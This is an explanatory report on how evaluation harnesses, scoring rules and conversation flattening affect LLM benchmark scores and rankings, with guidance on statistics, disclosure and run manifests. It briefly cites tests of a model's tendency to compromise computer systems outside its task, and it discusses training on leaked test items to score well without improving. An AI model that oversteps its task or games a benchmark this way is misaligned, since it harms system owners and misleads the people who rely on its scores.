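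UniDial-EvalKit lets testers choose how to combine the scores for different measures of one reply, for the replies in a conversation, and for the conversations in a dataset. By default, a conversation receives the score of its worst reply. Jia and colleagues used this rule for all seven of their benchmarks, including Multi-IF, and warn that their results may differ from those in the original papers. The five models they tested scored between 26.3 and 68.9 on Multi-IF, but these scores aren't comparable with an average over replies. The toolkit also limited each Multi-IF reply to 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered some scores further.

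The choice at the dataset stage matters when conversations have different lengths. Suppose a second conversation has one reply, with a score of 0.25. If the harness averages the replies within each conversation and then averages the two conversations, the result is (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.50. If it pools all five replies, the result is 3.25 ÷ 5 = 0.65, because the longer conversation counts four times as much as the shorter one.

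A single company may use different scoring rules for different tests. OpenAI's standard safety evaluations check only the final reply, while its tests with simulated mental-health conversations check every reply and report the share that follow its policies. If a conversation had 20 replies and only one, before the last, were unsafe, it would pass under the final-reply rule, score 95% by share of safe replies, and fail under the minimum rule.

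## How can a harness effect be told from noise, and can it change a ranking?

If TietAI had tested the same version of MDIA twice with the same harness, it would have got two different scores, because the agent's wording is partly random and the web it searches keeps changing. OpenAI could also have selected a different set of 525 items. A harness effect is credible only if it is larger than the difference these sources of variation would plausibly produce alone.

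### The error in a single score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average the system would reach over unlimited items of the same kind. It depends on the number of items, n, and the standard deviation of the item scores, s:

standard error = s ÷ √n

Cruz and Rey-Blanco report standard errors of about 0.022 for most of their full runs, which implies s ≈ 0.022 × √525 ≈ 0.50. That is about the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, so negative scores on some items probably contribute.

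The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard error than either run alone, √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time. MDIA's 6.6-point gain from native input is 2.1 standard errors, so it is barely significant. Its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant, assuming that OpenAI's score is about as uncertain as MDIA's. If the true gain from native input were exactly 6.6 points, a repeat of the experiment, analysed the same way, would give a significant result only about 57% of the time.

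### Comparing the same items

The 3.1-point error is too pessimistic for the flattening comparison, because it treats the two runs as if they had used different items. A paired comparison subtracts the two scores on each item and calculates the standard error from those differences. Items that are hard under both settings then cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation, where r is the correlation between the two sets of item scores:

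paired error² = error A² + error B² − 2 × r × error A × error B

If two scores each have a standard error of 2.2 points and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison gives the difference a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.1. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires only the item scores and no new runs.

Pairing could help even more here because 410 of the 525 items give MDIA the same input under both settings. Suppose the scores on those items don't change, while scores on the other 115 rise by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 525 differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the standard error of the overall gain is 1.2 points.

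These assumptions are generous. The 0.30 comes from the headline gain, the 0.5 is a guess, and MDIA would not write identical replies to the 410 items in two runs. The error grows with the rerun noise on those items:

| Standard deviation of score changes on the 410 items | Standard error of the overall gain | 6.6 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
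| Unpaired analysis | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The 410 items can only add noise to the estimate, so it is better to report the other 115 separately. Under the same assumptions, the score on those 115 items rises by 30 points with a standard error of 50 ÷ √115 ≈ 4.7 points. The gain is therefore 6.4 standard errors, however noisy the other items are. The formula may slightly understate the uncertainty for such a small group. Su and colleagues cite a warning by Bowyer and others (2025) that standard methods can be misleading when a benchmark has only a few hundred items.

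The 410 items are still useful as a control. Their average should barely change, and a clear rise would mean something besides the flattening had improved. MDIA's comparison needs this check because its two runs used different versions of the agent.

A tester should choose the subset before looking at the results. Whether an item has a second user message is fixed in advance. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco also tested a new rule for short prompts and broke down the results by medical specialty. Surgery gained 22.3 points on 17 items, and rheumatology lost 22.0 on eight. They conclude that the rule helps procedural specialties and hurts cognitive ones. Without pairing, the standard errors of these differences are about 17 and 25 points, and with more than 20 specialties, a few changes this large would be expected by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, adjusts for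 this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

Scores from the same conversation also aren't independent. If a harness grades ten turns of each conversation, an agent that misunderstands the first message may fail all ten. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each conversation or source text as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the usual formula.

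### The rerun as a yardstick

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from choosing particular items from the noise in a model's answers to those items. When two models' scores are paired on the same questions, the noise in the answers is usually larger, so averaging several answers per question helps a lot. On HumanEval, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain could differ for rubric scores.

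Setting the sampling temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50%, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. This removes the randomness in individual answers but triples the variance between questions.

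Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether switching an agent's loop changes its results more than rerunning the same loop does. They ran seven models in three coding loops (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software repair tasks, switching loops changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same loop also changed a median of 13%. The tasks that one loop alone solved in the first run were not the ones it alone solved in the second. This makes it hard to interpret the differences of up to 8 points that Vats and Golev found with single runs of 50 tasks.

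A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large, so Liu and Han also calculated how large each one could plausibly be. On a bigger set of 445 tasks, they found that eight of twelve differences between loops were unlikely to exceed 5 points in either direction.

Some differences were well above the noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two loops by 8 to 9 points on the bigger set, apparently because it didn't continue replies that reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, averaged over two runs each. So which loop scores higher may depend on the model.

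Even a careful standard error can omit part of the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If significant differences appear in this test more often than they should, the error estimate is too small. A tester could apply the same test to two runs of one harness setting before comparing that setting with another.

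### Two previews that pointed the wrong way

Full runs are expensive, so developers often try a change on a small sample first. TietAI did this twice, and both times a promising result became a loss on the full benchmark:

| Change to MDIA | Preview | All 525 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for short prompts (v1.0.38) | +3.4 points on 50 items | −2.5 points |
| Newer reasoning model (v1.0.39) | +3.1 points on 128 items | −1.65 points |

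With 50 items, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 10. A change with no effect would appear to gain at least 3.4 points in more than a third of such previews. With 128 items, the standard error of the difference is still about 6 points. Pairing would make both previews more precise, but a developer who adopts whatever does well in a small sample will still tend to pick changes that scored well by chance.

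*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt also often changes from one evaluation to the next when there are few test items. The paper recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which means preferring a reliably good score to a higher but less certain one.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco now sensibly require a full run before they adopt a change, but the full runs don't clearly show that these two changes did harm. The losses of 2.5 and 1.65 points are both smaller than the unpaired standard error of 3.1 points. They call the 1.65-point loss a "verified" regression and report that 75% of cases were unchanged. If the score changes in the other 25% had a standard deviation of 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points, and the loss would still be only 1.5 standard errors.

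By the usual formula, two independent runs need about 4,400 items each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 525 items each, the difference has to be almost 9 points for the same chance. Liu and Han's paired comparisons of pass-or-fail tasks are more sensitive. With 445 tasks, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, but with 45 tasks, they miss a difference of about 12 points about half the time.

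### Settings that depend on each other

Testing one change at a time can't reveal an interaction, such as the one that MDIA's developers inferred between the reasoning model and the flattening from three of the four runs needed. A full factorial design runs every combination. *MedicalHarness* applies it to five models, five agent loops and three repeated runs of 107 medical tasks, a total of 8,025 attempts. It then splits each average score into parts:

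score = overall mean + model effect + loop effect + interaction + deviation of that run

Suppose all runs average 50, one model averages 60 and one loop averages 55. Without an interaction, that model should average 65 in that loop. If it averages 70 instead, the interaction is +5. In *MedicalHarness*, the loop effect and the interaction together account for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

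These figures depend on which systems are included. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven loops and finds an interaction of +4.62 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose loop. Removing a different model, Qwen3.8, from the analysis changes the averages used to calculate this interaction and reduces it to +1.92 points.

Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences because they combine the errors of four scores. With MDIA's standard errors, an unpaired estimate would be uncertain by about 4.4 points, so the missing run would have settled the question only if the interaction was very large or TietAI had used a paired analysis. Restricting the paired analysis to the 115 items with follow-ups would reduce the error to about 1.4 points on the overall score, if each model's score changes had a standard deviation of 0.5.

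### When does the order change?

A harness change that shifts every system's score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact, however large the shift. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an example from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. When the agent loop changed on a set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude stayed 22 points ahead. The shift was not the same for every model, however, as o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

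*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also argues on statistical grounds that a shift shared by all models cancels out when they run under the same conditions, so only the interaction between model and loop can change their ranking. That interaction was small in the paper's data.

Flattening can reverse a ranking when systems differ in how well they handle conversations. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, merging the messages put the untrained version of Phi-4 slightly ahead of the trained version, even though the trained version was far better in conversation.

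Most of the evidence on whole rankings comes from other settings. Kendall's τ makes the results roughly comparable, because the share of pairs of systems that swap places is (1 − τ) ÷ 2. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the table, the results from Flathers and colleagues and from Hisada and colleagues concern scoring changes described in the previous section.

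| Study | What changed | τ | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flathers and colleagues | The grader | At least 0.93 | At most 4% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Minor wording of the prompt | Above 0.9 | Under 5% |
| Hisada and colleagues | The rubric | 0.82 | 9% |
| Dalerci and colleagues | The summarisation prompt | 0.68 | 16% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Shuffled answer options | 0.56 | 22% |
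| Alzahrani and colleagues | Correct answer always first | 0.45 | 27% |

Alzahrani and colleagues describe their τ values as rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, the values would mean that far more pairs had swapped than the same values of ordinary τ would. But recalculating two of them from the published scores gives ordinary τ, so the table treats them as ordinary τ.

Some models changed rank substantially in their tests. Yi-6b dropped from third place to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the option letters or when the scoring method changed. Llama2-7b rose from last place to first when the correct answer was always first, presumably because it tended to choose the first option. This ordering can also happen by accident. In a later study, *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) discloses that his loader put the correct answer first in all 679 questions from one benchmark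 under his main setting.

Parupudi gave 12 open models 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Compared with the main setting, the average τ was 0.42, so about 29% of pairs of models swapped order. Four models came first in at least one setting. Two of them did so only when the harness compared the probabilities of the options, and they won by one question and three questions. Of the other two, Gemma4-31b won 16 settings by a median of 181.5 questions, and Qwen3-14b won eight by a median of 98.5. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters changed the winner between these two under all six option orders. Parupudi doesn't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so answer extraction could explain part of this reversal.

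He also argues that the items a model answers consistently under all 26 settings don't support the order of neighbouring models. This test is too strict to show that the models are equally good. If one model gets an item right under 25 settings and another under only one, the item counts as unstable for both and is left out of the comparison, even though it clearly favours the first model.

Reversals can also be statistically significant in both directions. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of models under different prompt formats. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were significant on 1,000 examples. Because different formats suit different models, giving every model the same format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

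### Stable at the ends, unstable in the middle

Rankings tend to change most where scores are close together. When Dalerci and colleagues varied their summarisation prompt, individual models moved by up to seven places in a ranking of 15, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. In the middle of the ranking, a change of one or two points could move a model several places.

Liu and Han's published results show a similar pattern for coding agents. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 in every loop, and no other model solved more than 27. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was last in all three loops. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rank did change. It was clearly second in OpenCode but behind Claude and two other models in mini-SWE-agent.

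Smaller experiments report larger changes. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how well four models followed banking rules in five agent loops, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model, at 93.6%, when a reviewer checked its work, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the policy. The overall test for an interaction between model and loop gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance could reasonably explain the differences in how the models responded to the loops.

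*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one loop, tied with another in a second, and came last in a third. Each combination of model and loop had only 15 customer-service tasks, so one task was worth 6.7 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversed rankings, although one loop, OpenCode, suited all three models in its main comparison about equally well.

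GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional, so a harness that lowered GPT-5.4's score modestly more than Claude's could reverse their order. For example, if last-user flattening lowered GPT-5.4's score by 30 points on each of the 115 items with follow-ups but Claude's by only 24, Claude would lead by 0.2 points overall. None of these studies tests several systems on that benchmark with and without the earlier turns, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

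## What should an evaluation report disclose and log?

A tester who compares several systems has to decide whether to run them all in one fixed harness or let each developer use its own. This choice matters even when the report discloses it, because a fully documented comparison can still measure something other than what the tester wanted to know.

### One harness for all, or each system in its own

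A fixed harness makes scores comparable. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same agent loop, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that loop and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent loop. If Anthropic published only the higher score and its competitors published their scores from the shared loop, Claude's lead would look 9.5 points larger than it was in the shared loop.

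A shared loop can still suit some models better than others. The same paper tested three models in three loops on 100 software repairs, with two runs per combination. The minimal loop had no retries or checks. The improved loop compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full loop also checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. The models solved these percentages of the tasks:

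| Agent loop | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

Each model comes first in one of the loops, so the choice of a fixed loop would have decided which model won. But some leads are too small to establish which loop suits which model. Kimi K2.6's half-point lead in the improved loop is one success in 200 attempts. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal loop to the full one are less likely to be due to chance, and a test that used only the minimal loop would miss them.

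Letting each developer use its own loop shows what a system can do and is closer to what customers get. But the score then mixes the contributions of the model and the loop, and developers can tune the loop to the benchmark.

Safety test results can differ greatly between aAI product's own harness and a research harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on a model's tendency to compromise computer systems outside its task. The measured tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the production agent loop and system prompt than in OpenAI's research setup. Testing only in the research setup would therefore greatly overstate the product's risk, but testing only the product would miss what the same model might do in a loop that someone else builds.

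Where the budget allows, the best solution is to run each model in more than one agent loop and report every score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* sets the minimum at two models in each of two loops, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. A large leaderboard can use fewer runs by testing every system once in a shared loop and once in its own. Readers can then compare models on the shared-loop scores and products on the others, although this design can't fully separate the effects of model and loop.

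TietAI needs to compare MDIA with the bare Gemini 3.1 Pro model run through its own harness, instead of relying on OpenAI's score for that model. The difference between the two scores would show much more clearly what MDIA's tools and instructions add.

### Fair input for a conversation

A harness can give every system the same input and still test conversation unfairly. If it sends only the last user message, it puts the agents that are best at using earlier turns at the greatest disadvantage.

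Native multi-turn input is the right default for an agent that keeps the history, because its users will ask follow-up questions and expect it to remember what they said. Last-user input is a fair test only of a product that discards the history, such as a medical search box that treats every query separately. Someone who types "now give me a table of permitted foods" into that search box will get a poor answer in real life too, so the low score is accurate.

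Some products accept only a single string, so a multi-turn conversation must first be converted into a transcript. If the product's own software does this, the conversion is part of the system under test. If the tester writes the conversion code to connect the product to the benchmark, it is part of the evaluation harness, and the report should disclose it. A sensible rule for a leaderboard that mixes these products with others is to send each system the conversation in the form it receives in normal use and to label each score with that form.

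Reporting a second flattening strategy takes fairly little extra work. On HealthBench Professional, the tester has to rerun only the 115 items with follow-ups, which adds about 22% to the number of replies. The tester can use the replies to the other 410 items for both the native and the last-user score.

### What belongs beside the headline score

Most readers will see the headline score and never open the log, so details that could change how they interpret the score belong next to it. For a conversational benchmark, these are the input format, the share of multi-turn items, the grader and its version, the agent loop and some measure of uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is often missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

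All of this fits in a few lines. For MDIA v1.0.41, a report could print:

> The score on HealthBench Professional was 57.75 (standard error 2.35). The 525 items, 115 of which had follow-ups, were sent as native message lists to the intake agent only. GPT-5.4-2026-03-05 graded the responses at low reasoning effort, with the length correction.

Readers would have known that the specialist branches played no part in the score if the report had included the words "intake agent only". A similar note on input format would settle the question about OpenAI's score of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. A separate average for the 115 items with follow-ups would also be useful.

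For tests that extract a short answer, Mehta recommends reporting the share of replies from which an answer could be extracted, along with the prompt wrapper, the number of prompt tokens and the range of scores across wrappers. Without that share, readers can easily mistake a score as low as Phi-4's with the JSON prompt for a lack of knowledge.

How a harness treats failed replies can also change a score enough that the report should state it beside the score. Some harnesses give truncated and empty replies a score of zero, and others drop them. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus lists this choice among the details that published results often leave unclear. It alone moved Claude Opus 5's score on HealthBench-Psych by about a point.

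### A run manifest for the FODMAP item

The remaining settings belong in a run manifest, a machine-readable record that the harness writes automatically. Here is an invented manifest for a run that includes the FODMAP item. Its hashes are short strings computed from a file or text, and changing even one character of the input produces a different hash. The commit identifies the exact version of the harness code.

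| Setting for the whole run | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Dataset | HealthBench Professional, 525 items, file hash 7c1e09 |
| Harness code | Commit 3f9a2d1, no unsaved changes |
| System under test | Exact identifier of an open-weight model, no tools or agent loop |
| Flattening strategy | Native message list |
| System message | None |
| Chat template | Hash b802f4 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, at most 8,000 output tokens, no fixed random seed |
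| Retry rule | Up to three retries after an empty reply, then grade it as empty |
| Grader | GPT-5.4-2026-03-05, low reasoning effort, prompt hash 51d7ac |
| Length correction | 0.00294 points per character above or below 2,000 |

The manifest also needs a record for each item. This one uses the invented rubric with four criteria and the reply that put onion in the wrong column:

| Record for this item | Recorded value |
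|---|---|
| User messages | 2 |
| Rendered prompt | *start of user turn* · what is the FODMAP diet · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn* · (the full explanation) · *end of turn* · *start of user turn* · now give me a table of permitted foods · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn* |
| Attempts | 2, because the first reply was empty |
| Raw reply | Full text, 1,500 characters, finished normally |
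| Grader prompts | Full text of all four, with the conversation as a labelled transcript |
| Verdicts | Table: met. Staples: met. Dietitian: not met. Onion as permitted: met |
| Score | 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%, or 38.97% after the length correction |

Each part of the record lets someone check a different step. Another team can use the raw reply to try a different grader without running the model again. A reader can use the verdicts to recalculate the score and see how much the onion lowered it. The number of attempts shows that the model failed once before it answered, which the final reply alone would not reveal.

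### Why the rendered prompt matters more than a setting's name

The entry "native message list" records what the tester meant to send, which can differ from the rendered prompt that the model received. An endpoint may accept a list of messages but read only the last one. A chat template may insert a system message that the tester did not set, as Dream-7B's does. A long history may lose its opening messages because it exceeds a length limit.

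Setting names are also ambiguous. In TietAI's harness, "multiturn" means the agent receives the stored conversation. In the LM Evaluation Harness, "fewshot_as_multiturn" means the program presents worked examples as an invented dialogue. Someone comparing two logs could easily mistake these for the same setting. Reading the prompts would clear up the confusion. It would also reveal last-user flattening, because the FODMAP prompt would contain only the request for a table.

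The tester can save the exact rendered prompt for an open-weight model. For a hosted model, the best available record is the request exactly as the harness sent it, with a note that how the provider converted it into the final prompt is unknown.

The harness should save what it sends to the agent, and the agent loop should save every prompt it sends to its model, because the harness log alone may not show what the model received. For example, MDIA's harness could correctly log a full message list even if the intake step's dossier, which the later steps read, omitted the first question. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* would also have reports disclose changes that the loop makes to its configuration during a run, which a list of starting settings can't include.

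### Documentation in practice

Hisada and colleagues document JHealthBench-L, their Japanese adaptation of HealthBench cases, unusually well. They identify the simple-evals commit that supplied their grader prompt, 652c89d, and disclose one structural change, which moved the conversation and the criterion from just after the opening sentence to just before the final instruction. They print the beginnings of the hashes for the original prompt, the rearranged English version and the Japanese translation. Their tests confirm that the rearranged prompt contains the same lines as the original and that restoring the old order reproduces the original exactly.

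They also explain what happens when grading fails. The original code retries indefinitely when a verdict is unreadable, while theirs stops after 10 retries and leaves that reply out of the model's score. Counting a missing verdict as "not met" would lower the score for a positive criterion and raise it for a negative one.

For each model, they list the identifier in the request, the software that ran it, the sampling values, the reasoning setting and the dates of generation and grading. They also record which settings they left at the provider's default. They report that Gemini 3.8 Flash returned 6 empty replies out of 342. Another model's reasoning remained in 308 of its 342 outputs, so they include its scores only for reference.

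Even this documentation omits the input format from its table of model settings. The text says that Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions with its thinking mode off, the default in its chat template, but the table lists its thinking level as medium. Since the template controls this mode, the rendered prompts would probably show which is correct.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that MDIA's harness now logs the flattening strategy in every run manifest, which would have made their earlier comparisons much easier to follow. Their reproducibility statement gives "multiturn" as the strategy for all the paper's results, but their version history lists last-user flattening for every run up to v1.0.39. If each published score linked to its manifest, readers could see which statement applied.

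### Logging tools and shared formats

Testers can use existing tools for this logging. UK AISI describes its Inspect framework as a way to set up repeatable tests and keep detailed logs, traces, metrics and reports. Its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A trace that includes the messages would show what input the model received in a given run.

Logs from different programs are hard to compare unless they use the same fields. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a community repository for results. The EvalEval Coalition's documentation for the project describes a schema for both overall scores and data on individual items, a program that validates each submission, and converters for other formats.

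*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its system flags a result as hard to reproduce if it lacks any field from a short list. The list contains the temperature and output limit, and for agents also the harness, evaluation plan and limits on the run. It doesn't include the random seed, hardware or turn format.

Current reports rarely disclose everything on even this short list. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one field. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits. Where a developer and an outside party had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developer's reports contained none of the basic fields, while the outside reports contained an average of 16.6% of them.

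Benchmark papers have similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) audited eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older kinds of test. Seven of the eight agent papers described the harness in part, and one did not describe it. The main omission was a hash of the software environment the agent works in, so a later team couldn't confirm that it was using the same one.

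*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a more detailed form called a Harness Card. It covers seven layers of an agent system: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (the logs and traces it keeps), verification and governance. By comparing two cards, a reader could learn, for example, that only one of the agents retries failed tool calls.

According to Chlebus, NVIDIA publishes the full evaluation configuration with each release, starting with its Nemotron 3 Nano model. Other teams can run the same configuration instead of reconstructing it from a description.

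These approaches differ in how well they cover turn formatting:

| Format or recommendation | What it records | Turn formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fields, Reuel and colleagues | Temperature and output limit; for agents also harness, plan and limits | Not included |
| *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner and colleagues | Settings including temperature, output limit, prompt template and reasoning | Visible only if the template shows it |
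| Harness Card, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Seven layers of the agent system | Covers context compression but doesn't name flattening |
| Mehta | Wrapper, prompt tokens, readable replies and score range | Depends on whether "wrapper" includes the conversation's layout |
| NVIDIA, described by Chlebus | Prompts, sampling and scoring | Visible if the prompt configuration shows it |
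| Cruz and Rey-Blanco | Flattening strategy, prompt templates, item outputs, grader settings and uncertainty | Named explicitly |

A result can therefore satisfy a reporting format and still omit a setting that changes the score by several points. If TietAI submitted MDIA's scores with and without the earlier turns, and both records gave the same temperature, output limit, harness name, evaluation plan and run limits, both would pass the minimum check from Reuel and colleagues. Their system also flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5%, and lists the settings that differ. It would flag the gap between MDIA's scores but couldn't list flattening as a possible cause unless someone had recorded it. A required field for turn format would fix this, and a sample of rendered prompts would be even better.

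According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website, results will appear as verified if organisations submit them through their own Hugging Face account. The mark identifies who submitted the score, but the harness could still have dropped half the conversation.

### Cost, leaks and secrets

Detailed logs of a conversational benchmark take up little storage. If a run has 525 items with 20 grader calls each, and each call has 10,000 characters, the grading log contains 105 million characters, or about 105 megabytes of plain English text before compression. Long agent runs produce much more, but a log can store the repeated history once instead of copying it for every step.

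Staff time is a more serious expense. Reuel and colleagues note that manual forms duplicate work and that few teams have adopted them. An automatic manifest avoids most of this work. Extra grading can also be cheap. Hisada and colleagues calculate a price of $0.00084 per verdict for Gemini 3.8 Flash with a batch discount, so a second verdict for each of the 10,500 in the example would cost about $9. Rerunning a whole agent could cost far more, so it makes sense to limit some comparisons to the items with follow-ups.

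Publishing the logs could also leak the test. A rendered prompt contains the question, and a grader prompt contains a criterion for the answer, so a model trained on them could learn to score well without becoming better at medicine. Hisada and colleagues compress their text files, which makes web crawlers less likely to add them to training data. Every record also contains two canary strings, unique pieces of text that help trace leaked data to its source. These measures can't stop someone from deliberately training on the test.

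Privacy is harder to protect when the conversations come from real users. *Harness-Bench* obtained authorisation to use its source logs, removed identifying details and checked whether it had permission to redistribute them. A medical agent's logs may need extra care because the agent's tools can retrieve patient records that were not in the original conversation.

There is a way to disclose the flattening without publishing any of the text. The harness can replace each message with its length and keep the roles and markers. For the FODMAP item, with a 900-character explanation, native input would look like this:

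> *start of user turn* · [23 characters] · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn* · [900 characters] · *end of turn* · *start of user turn* · [38 characters] · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn*

With last-user flattening, only the 38-character message would remain, and a labelled transcript would appear as one long user message. This way, readers could check the structure of every prompt while the full text stayed in a restricted archive for auditors.

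Companies may also want to keep their system prompts and agent instructions secret. They can publish a hash of the prompt instead, which lets an auditor with access to the prompt confirm that it is the one used in the test. Comparing hashes shows whether two runs used the same prompt. Outsiders can't learn what the prompt contains from the hash alone, so it can't replace an audit. If the text is short or predictable, someone may be able to recover it by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Adding a secret random string to the text before hashing prevents this.

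Restricted access is useful only if outsiders can get it. TietAI has published its results, but its harness, prompts and grader transcripts are available only on request. That is better than keeping them private, but it relies on the company still having the files and agreeing to share them. Depositing them with an independent archive would be safer. Protecting an agent's instructions is a weak reason for not disclosing the flattening strategy, since describing it as "native message list" reveals nothing about those instructions.

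Disclosure also can't stop a developer from trying many settings and publishing the one that scores highest. Mehta warns that measures of prompt sensitivity could help people search for wrappers that inflate scores. Developers can make this kind of selection harder by committing to a configuration before the test and reporting every setting they try. Hisada and colleagues did something similar for their grader by fixing the selection rule before they compared nine candidates. A dated public plan would let others check such a commitment, but none of the 635 benchmarks Reuel and colleagues examined had a link to one in its record.
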